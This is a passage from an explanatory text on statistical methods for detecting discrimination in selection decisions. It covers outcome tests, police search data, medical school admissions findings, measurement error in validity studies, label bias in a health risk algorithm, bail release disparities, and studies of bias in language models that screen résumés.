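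Gaebler and Goel consider the approach statistically compelling where it applies, but it requires close to random assignment and records that identify each decision maker. An employer that scores every applicant with the same program and never changes the cutoff has no stricter or more lenient decision makers to compare.

### Combining selection rates with outcomes

Gaebler and Goel's own test, the "robust outcome test," uses much less information. It indicates discrimination against a group only if its members are selected less often *and* those selected perform better. In the scholarship example with one cutoff of 80 percent, the committee selects 20 percent of group A and 12.5 percent of group B. Group A's winners do better, but its members are also selected more often, so the test correctly does not indicate bias.

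Let R be the selector's estimate of a person's chance of success, and let f₁ and f₂ be the distributions of R among the applicants in each group. The result requires a monotone likelihood ratio, the condition that came up in the model of a single cutoff. In symbols,

f₂(r) / f₁(r) only rises, or only falls, as r increases.

In words, group 2's share of the applicants steadily rises, or steadily falls, from the least promising to the most. If group 2 makes up a share p of all applicants, its share at level r is

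P(G = 2 | R = r) = p · f₂(r) / [ p · f₂(r) + (1 − p) · f₁(r) ],

which rises when the ratio rises and falls when it falls.

Suppose each group's distribution covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and the selector accepts members of group g when R is at least t_g. The proposition states that if

P(D = 1 | G = 2) < P(D = 1 | G = 1) and P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 2) > P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 1),

then t₂ > t₁.

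Gaebler and Goel prove this by assuming that group 2's cutoff is no higher than group 1's and showing that the two inequalities then can't both hold. With a monotone likelihood ratio, one group is stronger, in that at any shared cutoff its selection rate is at least as high as the other group's and its selected members succeed at least as often.

- Suppose group 2 is stronger. If both groups faced the cutoff t₁, the selection rate would be at least as high in group 2. Lowering group 2's cutoff from t₁ to t₂ can only add people, so its selection rate still isn't lower, and the first inequality fails.
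- Suppose group 1 is stronger. If both groups faced the cutoff t₁, the selected members of group 1 would succeed at least as often. Lowering group 2's cutoff adds people less likely to succeed than those already selected, which can only reduce its success rate. The second inequality fails.

So when the condition holds, at least one of the two comparisons, of selection rates or of outcomes, must give the right direction. An analyst who doesn't know which group is stronger can therefore trust the result when the comparisons agree, but can't tell which one to trust when they disagree.

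Gaebler and Goel also prove a more general version in which the outcome can be an amount, such as the profit on a loan, and the selector doesn't have to follow a sharp cutoff. For example, the result holds if the chance of approval rises smoothly with R and responds about equally strongly to R in both groups.

### When the combined test fails

The condition fails when one group's chances are much more spread out than the other's. This happens in Gaebler and Goel's lending example, where a single cutoff approves 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other. Borrowers in the first group repay 62 percent of the time and those in the second repay 67 percent of the time, so the combined test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group.

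The same thing happens in the scholarship example if the committee lowers its standard to a 20 percent chance of graduating. It then selects 80 percent of group A and 87.5 percent of group B, and the students selected have average chances of graduating of 60 percent in group A and 55 percent in group B. It looks as if the committee held group A to a higher standard, although it applied the same standard to both groups.

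The outcome test can even indicate discrimination against the wrong group. In Simoiu and colleagues' hypothetical example, officers searched red drivers more often and found contraband less often, but blue drivers could still be the ones searched on less evidence.

An analyst should therefore worry when a selector knows much more about one group. For example, a bank may have long credit histories for some applicants and little data on others. Its estimates will cluster around the average for applicants with little data and range widely for the rest. If the bank approves most people, the combined test may indicate discrimination against the applicants with long histories.

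Gaebler and Goel checked the condition with data on online loan applicants, law school applicants, defendants, and people stopped by police. They estimated each person's chance of the relevant outcome (repaying the loan, passing the bar exam, reoffending, or carrying contraband) and plotted the minority share at each level of estimated chance. In each case the share rose or fell fairly steadily, though never perfectly. These checks are approximate because the researchers had less information than the original decision makers and, for loans, saw repayment only among people who had received one.

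They then used the estimated risks to simulate selection with many pairs of cutoffs. When the combined test reported discrimination, it almost always identified the right group, and when the cutoffs were equal, it was almost always inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test often identified the favored group as the victim. The combined test was inconclusive more often when the groups' average risks were further apart, because a selector must then treat the weaker group much more harshly before its selected members outperform the others. The simulation is good evidence that moderate violations of the condition do little harm, but it treated the estimated risks as correct, so it doesn't address errors in the records of outcomes.

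### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. Within each agency, they compared groups by how often officers searched the people they stopped and how often those searches found contraband. If officers searched one group more often and found contraband less often, the test classified the searches of that group as based on weaker evidence.

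It indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. By contrast, the ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than they did Black people, which would be surprising given other research on police searches.

These counts depend only on the direction of two differences, so a small agency could be included by chance. But chance can't explain the overall pattern, because if both directions were coin flips, about 14 of the 56 agencies would appear to discriminate against Black people and about 14 against white people. The result is good evidence of a widespread double standard, though weaker evidence against any particular small agency. The test doesn't measure the size of the double standard or any bias in whom officers stopped.

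### Average scores of admitted medical students

Since May 2026, the US Justice Department has accused several medical schools of illegally favoring Black and Hispanic applicants. Part of its evidence is a comparison of the entry scores of the students each school admitted, a method related to the outcome test.

The first of these findings concerned the University of California, Los Angeles, where, according to Duke Law, the Department found that admitted Black and Hispanic applicants had lower academic qualifications, on average, than admitted white and Asian applicants. A week later, the Justice Department sent Yale's lawyer a letter titled *United States' April 11, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026). It sent two more letters, both titled *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings*, to UC Davis (Justice Department, June 2026) and UC San Diego (Justice Department, July 2026). The table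 shows figures from these three letters for the classes entering in 2024. The MCAT is the standard admission test for American medical schools.

| | MCAT, Black students admitted | MCAT, white students admitted | Black applicants admitted | White applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale (medians) | 517 | 523 | not given | not given |
| UC Davis (averages) | 507 | 513 | 8.0%, including Hispanic applicants | 1.4% |
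| UC San Diego (medians) | 512 | 518 | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The Department wrote that such consistent differences could not be a coincidence. That is surely right, but the serious alternatives to discrimination aren't coincidences.

One alternative is infra-marginality, which means that the admitted students' average MCAT scores could differ between groups even if a school applied a single cutoff. But the difference would probably be small. Suppose scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, one group averages one standard deviation lower, and the school admits the top 10 percent of the higher-scoring group. The admitted students' averages would then differ by only 0.13 standard deviations. Judging by the percentiles in the letters, the actual gaps are between about 0.6 and 0.8 standard deviations of all test takers' scores.

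At Davis and San Diego, Black applicants were also more likely to be admitted, and those admitted had lower scores. If we treat the score as the outcome, both halves of the combined test indicate a lower bar for Black applicants. An analysis in City Journal, a conservative magazine, found that at 13 of 23 medical schools that supplied data, admitted Black applicants had lower average MCAT scores than rejected applicants from other groups. A single score cutoff could not produce that result, whatever the distribution of scores in each group.

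So these schools almost certainly did not choose students by a single cutoff on test scores, and medical schools don't claim to. They also consider interviews, experience and, at Davis, a measure of social and economic disadvantage. For example, a hypothetical school might admit anyone who scores 100, and anyone who scores 90 and grew up poor. In both group 1 and group 2, 5 percent of applicants score 100 and 15 percent score 90. At every score, 10 percent of applicants in group 1 and 60 percent in group 2 grew up poor.

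| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted with a score of 100 | 5% | 5% |
| Admitted with a score of 90 | 1.5% | 9% |
| Total admitted | 6.5% | 14% |
| Average score of those admitted | 97.7 | 93.6 |

This school never considers race, yet it admits group 2 at more than twice the rate and with lower average scores. Comparing average scores can't distinguish it from a school that sets a lower admission cutoff for group 2.

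UC Davis's figures suggest that disadvantage may not explain everything there. The Department's letter reproduces a simulation by the school's admissions dean, Mark Henderson, using applicants from 2011 to 2013. Underrepresented minorities were 22 percent of those applicants. If a school admitted the top 5 percent by grades and scores alone, these groups would make up 10.7 percent of the class. With a double adjustment for disadvantage, they would make up 22.7 percent, about the same as their share of applicants. Because this adjustment only roughly equalizes admission rates, it is a poor explanation for rates that differ by a factor of more than five. However, the school may now give disadvantage more weight, and it also considers other factors, such as whether applicants fit its mission of serving California's needs.

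The Department also compared applicants with similar academic credentials, and told Yale that a Black applicant had up to 29 times the odds of getting an interview that an equally strong Asian applicant had. Odds can make such a gap sound larger than it is. If the Asian applicant had a 10 percent chance, 29 times the odds would give the Black applicant a 76 percent chance, which is still a very large difference. At Ohio State, the Department found that Black applicants who reached the interview stage were about 2.8 times as likely to be admitted as Asian applicants with equal credentials, according to AiSeek's *Justice Department finds race discrimination in Ohio State medical admissions* (2026).

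These comparisons are better evidence than the averages because they start with applicants and don't mix strong applicants with marginal ones. But they are adjusted benchmark tests, so omitted variables can distort them. The phrase "as much as" suggests that 29 is the largest of several estimates. The letter to Yale doesn't describe the model or its margin of error.

UC Davis told reporters that the findings misrepresented its rigorous and individualized process (Insurance Journal (2026)), and UCLA said its admissions were "based on merit" (Fortune (2026)). Times Higher Education's *Medical School admissions investigated by US government* (2026) reported that experts had questioned the government's evidence and analysis. In Balls & Strikes' *Trump DOJ* (2026), Madiba Dennie argues that the Department is treating the mere presence of Black students as proof of discrimination.

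Dennie's criticism applies to one part of the case against Yale. The university had told the Supreme Court that no race-neutral policy would produce enough diversity, so the Department took the lack of change after the 2023 ruling as a sign that Yale had ignored the ruling. But Yale could have been wrong about the alternatives or could have found new ones. The criticism doesn't rebut the comparison of applicants with similar credentials.

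Admissions documents are sometimes more informative than statistics because they show differences in cutoffs directly, rather than leaving them to be inferred from averages. Before the 2023 ruling, UC San Diego let underrepresented minority applicants into its second tier with an MCAT score at the 50th percentile and a grade average of 3.10. Other applicants needed the 83rd percentile and 3.50, unless they came from a disadvantaged background. The school later removed race from the rule, but reviewers could still see applicants' race in the next two admission cycles.

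At Davis, Henderson had described the school's approach as "class-based affirmative action." The Department treats the disadvantage scale as a deliberate substitute for race. A regression could show how much of the gap the scale accounts for, but it could not settle whether a school may lawfully adopt a neutral preference partly to increase racial diversity.

None of the three letters compares how the admitted students later performed, so none contains an outcome test in Becker's sense. The schools could supply students' licensing exam results and ratings from their clinical training. If Black students did worse on average, infra-marginality could still explain the gap. A better comparison would be between students from different groups whom each school only just admitted, to see whether they became equally good doctors.

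## When the measure of ability is itself a proxy

Test scores, supervisors' ratings and arrest records stand in for something nobody observes directly. Analysts who control for a score in a regression, or compare later performance in an outcome test, usually treat the measure as if it were ability. Errors in the measure can create a gap between groups that a selector treated alike, or hide one between groups treated differently.

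### How employers validate a test

An employer that needs to show that a test is job-related usually runs a validity study. In a criterion study, it correlates test scores with later job performance, most often measured by supervisors' ratings. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict the ratings at all, and 1 means they predict them perfectly. In a content study, the employer shows that the test is a sample of the work, as when a translation agency asks applicants to translate a page. This requires no performance data, but it suits specific skills better than broad traits such as intelligence.

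Only people who got the job have performance ratings, so a criterion study leaves out everyone the employer rejected. If the employer hired by test score, the correlation will be weaker, because the people it hired have similar scores. For example, if the correlation would be 0.50 among all applicants, it is 0.33 among the top-scoring half and 0.23 among the top tenth. Psychologists call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation among employees, and let U be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. The corrected estimate for all applicants is

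R = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)].

For an employer that hired the top half, U is about 1.66, and the formula turns 0.33 back into 0.50.

The correction exaggerates validity if U is too large. Many studies test current employees whom the company hired by some other method. Their scores may vary almost as much as applicants' do, so a correlation of 0.33 needs little correction. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that earlier reviews had routinely overcorrected. The table compares some of its estimates with those in an influential 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions.

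| Selection measure | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Sackett and colleagues concluded that selection procedures remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The new ranking of procedures also matters for disparate impact, because a cognitive test with a large score gap between groups is harder to defend if a structured interview predicts performance better.

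*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the case for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected for range restriction. Critics point out that most of the new estimates are effectively uncorrected, which makes them too low wherever employers had already hired on something related to the test. Others object that the new figure for cognitive tests ignores differences in the complexity of jobs. The right correction depends on how much applicants' scores varied, which many of the original studies didn't record. But even under the older estimate of 0.51, cognitive tests account for only about a quarter of the variation in performance, and under the newer one they account for about a tenth.

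### Random error in a score

Suppose a manager knows each applicant's ability, A, and hires on that alone. An analyst who wants to check for discrimination sees only a test score, S, which equals ability plus random error. The score's reliability, ρ, is the share of its variation within each group that comes from ability. If μ_g is the average ability of group g, and ability and error are both normally distributed, the expected ability of someone with score s is

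E[A | S = s, G = g] = ρs + (1 − ρ)μ_g.

A very high score is probably due partly to luck, so the best estimate of the person's ability lies between the score and the group's average. If the two groups have different averages, the estimates differ even for people with the same score:

gap at equal scores = (1 − ρ)(μ₁ − μ₂).

With a reliability of 0.8 and a difference of half a standard deviation in average ability, the gap is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 standard deviations. Suppose group 1 averages 0, group 2 averages −0.5, and the manager hires everyone whose ability is at least 0. Among applicants who score exactly 0, the manager hires 50 percent of group 1 but only 41 percent of group 2. This looks like discrimination to the analyst, although the manager applied the same cutoff to everyone.

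Controlling for the score has removed only four-fifths of the original half-point difference. The remaining gap is omitted-variable bias, which a better measure of ability will reduce but a larger sample of applicants won't. For example, averaging two equally good tests with independent errors raises the reliability to 0.89 and cuts the false gap to about 0.06.

The problem disappears if the manager saw only the score the analyst has and hired on it, because applicants with equal scores then have equal chances of being hired. The analyst therefore needs to know what the manager saw as well as how reliable the test is.

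### Direct and reverse regression

In the early 1980s, this problem led to a dispute about how to test for discrimination in pay. The usual method, direct regression, compares the pay of men and women with the same qualifications. Conway and Roberts (1983), in *Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination*, proposed comparing the qualifications of men and women with the same pay. In the simplest case the two regressions are

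pay = a + bG + cS + error,

S = k + dG + m · pay + error.

Hull (2015) explains in *14.662 Recitation 10*, a set of teaching notes, that if qualifications determine pay exactly and men earn more than equally qualified women, then men must be less qualified than equally paid women. When qualifications don't determine pay exactly, comparing pay at equal qualifications and comparing qualifications at equal pay can give conflicting results.

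The table shows three employers that treat both groups alike. Group 2's average ability is again half a standard deviation lower, the test has a reliability of 0.8, and "luck" is the random part of pay, which makes up a fifth of the variation in pay within each group.

| What determines pay | Direct regression, at equal scores | Reverse regression, at equal pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | Group 2 earns 0.1 less | No gap |
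| The score, plus luck | No gap | Group 2 scores 0.1 lower |
| Ability, plus luck | Group 2 earns 0.1 less | Group 2 scores 0.1 lower |

In the last row, random error produces two opposite results. Direct regression suggests that the employer underpays group 2, while reverse regression suggests that it underpays group 1, whose members seem to need higher scores to earn the same amount.

The main argument for reverse regression was that qualifications are measured with error. Goldberger (1984) showed in *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* that this error is not enough to make the method correct. Whether it is correct also depends on how the qualifications relate to productivity and whether anything else affects pay. In *Employment Discrimination*, Green and Ferber (1984) applied Goldberger's suggested test to faculty salaries at a large university. Their 11 estimates of discrimination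 were inconsistent with one another and with the estimate from a combined reverse regression. If the model behind reverse regression had been right, the estimates would have differed only by chance.

When there is only one noisy score and all the errors are random, the true gap lies between the direct and reverse estimates, with both expressed in units of pay. An analyst can therefore report the two estimates as bounds. If there are many qualifications and the data omit some of them, the true gap may fall outside these bounds.

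Comparing the entry scores of admitted medical students across groups is a crude reverse regression, because it holds the admission decision fixed and compares qualifications. If one group's admitted students have lower scores, that could partly be because scores are imperfectly related to admission.

### Two definitions of a fair test

In 1968 the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed that a test is fair if people with the same score go on to perform equally well, on average, whatever their group:

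E[Y | S = s, G = 1] = E[Y | S = s, G = 2] for every score s.

If one line relating scores to performance fits both groups, the test is fair in this sense. A common line overpredicts for a group if the group's members perform worse than predicted, and underpredicts if they perform better.

Robert Thorndike, another psychologist, objected in 1971 that a test could meet this standard and still exclude too many members of the lower-scoring group. He wanted each group's selection rate to be proportional to the share of the group that would succeed:

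P(D = 1 | G = 1) / P(success | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 2) / P(success | G = 2).

These definitions conflict even in a simple case. Suppose test scores average 0 in group 1 and −1 in group 2, and both scores and performance have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The test has a validity of 0.5, and expected performance is half the score for everyone, so Cleary's condition holds. Anyone who performs at 0 or above succeeds.

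| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed at the job | 50% | 31% |
| Hired, if everyone needs a score of 0 | 50% | 16% |
| Hired, if group 2 needs only −0.5 | 50% | 31% |

With one cutoff for both groups, the employer hires as many members of group 1 as would succeed, but only about half as many members of group 2 as would succeed. Some of those hired will fail, and many of those rejected would have succeeded. The employer hires about two-thirds of the people in group 1 who would succeed but only about a third of those in group 2. The groups fare differently because they differ by one standard deviation on the test but only half a standard deviation in performance.

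Lowering group 2's cutoff to −0.5 satisfies Thorndike's definition. But the employer then hires someone from group 2 who scores −0.3 and rejects someone from group 1 with the same score and the same expected performance. The conflict between the definitions shrinks as the test gets better and disappears with a perfect test, which is a reason to look for more valid measures before arguing over which definition is right.

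Cleary studied three racially integrated colleges. At two, she found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and white students, and at the third, the common line overpredicted Black students' grades. Later American research has mostly found no difference or modest overprediction for Black and Hispanic students and employees. Admission tests tend to underpredict women's college grades.

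Overprediction is evidence against the claim that a test underestimates a group's later grades or ratings, but it has more than one explanation. An unreliable test is enough to produce it, even when ability has the same effect on performance in both groups. In the example with a reliability of 0.8, members of group 2 perform 0.1 standard deviations worse than members of group 1 with the same score. Prejudiced supervisors could also produce it by giving the group's good workers low ratings.

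### When errors in the target differ by group

Supervisors' ratings can undermine both a validity study and an outcome test. Suppose an employer demands more ability from group 2, so that its hires from that group are on average 0.3 standard deviations better than its hires from group 1. If supervisors underrate the group 2 hires by the same amount, the average ratings in the two groups will be equal, and an outcome test will not detect the higher standard. A program trained on those ratings may favor whatever characteristics distinguish group 1 from group 2.

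This kind of error in the outcome a program learns to predict is called label bias. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes nobody can observe, such as true criminal behavior, from those people could measure but usually don't, such as detailed health needs.

The best-known example comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The industry estimated at the time that such algorithms covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had risk scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the care program,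 and it prompted doctors to consider the program for patients above the 55th.

The program did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. With cost as the measure of performance, the score roughly met Cleary's standard.

It failed that standard for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anemia and kidney disease than white patients with the same score. The severity measures matter because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who see doctors less often. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions,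 partly because Black patients faced barriers to getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how sick they were.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

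| The model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from costs to conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, to 26.7 percent. A larger, often-quoted estimate from the study is that removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients above the automatic threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But that simulation replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients using the number of conditions each person turned out to have, which no model can know in advance. The 26.7 percent figure is therefore a better guide to what a real program could have achieved.

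The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting an index of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They kept cost as the target but removed past costs and demographic variables from the model's inputs. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients, than the full model.

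More information can make predictions worse when a model predicts a proxy instead of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer offenses to acquire the record, and so may be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will give that person a higher risk score if it includes neighborhood. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that leaving out a variable improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other variables held constant, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. This condition is difficult to check because doing so requires some knowledge of the true outcome.

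Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient would have. On average it looked accurate, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But it underpredicted by 0.78 conditions for the third of records that belonged to patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and it overpredicted for healthier patients. Nearly half of the Black patients' records were in the sicker group, compared with a third of the white patients'. So part of the racial gap arose because the score underestimated the illness of very sick patients of both races. A gap remained between Black and white patients with similar records, so better predictions for the sickest patients would not have entirely removed the racial gap.

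Finding a better target may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three outcomes from a sample of 1,024 patients.

### Outcomes missing for those rejected

Even a perfect measure of performance provides no data on people who were never selected. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and it is hardest to solve when the selectors used information that wasn't recorded.

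Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, avoided the problem for judges in New York City. They asked whether judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again if released. Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants.

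The method takes two steps.

1. Estimate the average risk of each racial group, including the people in jail. The court's rotation assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges working at the same time and place saw similar defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk. No judge did, but some came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those released, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100 percent. Their main estimates of average risk were 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

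2. Use the average risk to work out release rates for people with the same potential. Let L be a group's release rate, m the misconduct rate among those released, and μ the group's average risk. Then

release rate among those who would not commit misconduct = L(1 − m) / (1 − μ),

release rate among those who would = Lm / μ.

Judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants. About 20.4 percent of white defendants were released and committed misconduct, so 56.3 percent were released and did not. Dividing 56.3 by 65.4, the percentage of white defendants who would not commit misconduct if released, gives a release rate of 86 percent for that group. The same calculation gives 82 percent for Black defendants. Among those who would commit misconduct, the release rates are 59 percent for white defendants and 53 percent for Black defendants. Judges therefore released white defendants at higher rates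 in both categories. The calculation does not require knowing which detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

After adjusting for the court and time of each case, Arnold and colleagues found a 6.8-point gap in release rates between white and Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 4.2 points, or 62 percent of the total. Other ways of extending the curve put the share at 79 percent. With white defendants' average risk at 34.6 percent, Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6 percent, rather than the estimated 43.6 percent, to explain the whole gap. The result is strong because it doesn't depend much on the exact curve.

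Unlike the comparison of marginal defendants in Miami and Philadelphia, this method doesn't require a lenient judge to release everyone a strict judge would. It also counts disparities that arise when judges rely on accurate group averages, which an outcome test can miss. It still relies on the recorded outcome. If the police are more likely to arrest Black defendants who commit new crimes, the data exaggerate their relative risk and the method understates discrimination. The researchers found a similar disparity when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

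The method would be much harder to use in hiring. New York's judges released 73 percent of defendants, so the curve didn't have to extend far. For an employer that rejects most applicants, it would have to extend much further.

### Testing language models that screen résumés

Researchers can also get around missing outcomes by creating applicants whose relative qualifications are known. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* to test whether language models pick the better-qualified of two candidates. The pymetrics study could not check whether better-qualified candidates were picked.

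The researchers used two language models to write résumés that met the requirements of 186 job descriptions. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added the same number of preferred ones, so that one résumé in each pair was better by design. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 compared the résumés in each pair and could decline to choose.

When the résumés differed by three qualifications, the best models chose correctly at least 98 percent of the time. With only one difference, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in about 90 percent of pairs, GPT-5 in about 87 percent and Llama 3.3 70B in 47 percent. Most of these errors were refusals to choose. Across all the pairs, GPT-5 picked the worse candidate less than 1 percent of the time, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B about 18 percent. An employer could send the undecided pairs to a person, but a ranking system that has to choose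 would get some of them wrong.

The researchers also had the models compare equally qualified candidates whose names or awards indicated their race and sex. The right answer was to choose neither, but most models did that less than 90 percent of the time. When required to choose, several models selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. A model can therefore be good at recognizing better qualifications and still favor candidates by race or sex when their qualifications are equal.

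Accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés posted online. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones may have improved on these results. But the study is closer to a content study than a criterion study. It tests whether a model detects the qualifications in a job description and can't show whether people with those qualifications do the job better, so a model that correctly applied Duke Power's diploma requirement would have scored well.

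## Proxies inside selection algorithms and less discriminatory alternatives

Developers of hiring software usually keep race and sex out of a model's inputs, partly because they fear that using them would itself be discrimination. But the model can still treat groups differently because the remaining inputs contain information about race and sex.

### How a model can reconstruct the group

Suppose two groups are equally large, and an application form has 25 yes-or-no items, such as whether the applicant lives in a certain part of town or played a certain sport. Each item is true of 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2, and the items are unrelated to one another within each group. Anyone who guesses an applicant's group from a single item will be right only 60 percent of the time.

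By Bayes' rule, however, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the applicant belongs to group 1 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. An applicant with 15 yeses and 10 noes has odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, of belonging to group 1, which is a probability of 88 percent.

| Number of items | Groups guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

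Deleting one of the 25 items as a proxy lowers the accuracy of the guesses only from 84.6 to 83.6 percent. In real data the items overlap, since people from the same neighborhood often attend the same schools. Extra items therefore add less information than the table suggests. Deleting one also has less effect, because a retrained model can shift the deleted item's weight to the others.

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), use the term "redundant encodings" for group membership that other data happen to encode. A model can use this information without anyone intending it to, because the information makes the model more accurate whenever the groups differ on the outcome in the training data, whether they really perform differently or supervisors underrated one of them. The model doesn't have to infer anyone's group, since small weights on many items can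 add up to a large difference between groups. For example, if each item is worth one point and group 1 averages 5 points more than group 2, deleting one item might only reduce the difference to 4.8.

### Proxies and real predictors

Some features predict performance only because they correlate with group membership, while others also predict it within each group. In a hypothetical lending example, 80 percent of group 1 and 60 percent of group 2 would repay a loan.

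| | Subscribes to a certain magazine | Has a steady income |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group 1 / group 2 with the feature | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| Group 1 repays, with / without it | 80% / 80% | 90% / 65% |
| Group 2 repays, with / without it | 60% / 60% | 75% / 50% |
| Everyone repays, with / without it | 72% / 68% | 84% / 56% |

Subscribers repay 4 percentage points more often overall, but only because more of them belong to group 1. Within either group, subscribing to the magazine does not predict repayment. The overall difference is omitted-variable bias, with group membership as the omitted variable. Group 1 repays 20 points more often than the other group, and its share is 20 points higher among subscribers than among non-subscribers, which produces a difference of 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 points.

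By contrast, applicants with a steady income have an 84 percent chance of repaying, compared with 56 percent for those without one. Steady income raises the repayment rate by 25 points within each group, and only 3 of the 28 points come from tracking the group. A lender that couldn't use it would have to treat both kinds of applicant the same. A lender that approves only people with a steady income accepts 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2. This is still an adverse effect, but the lender has a real justification to offer.

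One remedy is to include group membership when fitting the model and then give everyone the same group value when scoring people. The magazine's weight then falls to zero, and steady income keeps its 25 points. But the developer has to collect group data, and the outcome in the training data has to be accurate for both groups.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests a method that changes an applicant's protected traits and known proxies to the values of the advantaged group, then scores the applicant again. In the census records used for the test, 30.4 percent of men and 10.9 percent of women had high incomes. Correcting the decisions that changed after rescoring raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because "merit" features such as education and weekly hours were still correlated with the protected traits. The remaining gap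 isn't necessarily a failure, since some of those features may be legitimate predictors, as steady income can be. A more serious problem is that the method can't detect proxies the auditor didn't list.

### Language models and applicants' names

Language models can read a whole résumé, including the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. The study used four pairs for each of 6,006 real US job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. It told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether an applicant should get a phone screen.

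| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Because the profiles come in pairs, only the pairs with different answers are informative. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. If names had no effect on average, these counts would be about equal. McNemar's test divides their difference, minus one, by the square root of their sum, which gives 509/37.4, or 13.6 standard errors.

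Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favored Black names, seven of them even after a strict correction for multiple testing, and the other four showed no significant gap. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first overcorrected for the bias in the models' original data and then moved toward neutrality. The results fit this account, but they include only one older-generation model. The evidence that many newer models favor Black and female names, at least with this prompt, is much stronger than the evidence about how the change happened.

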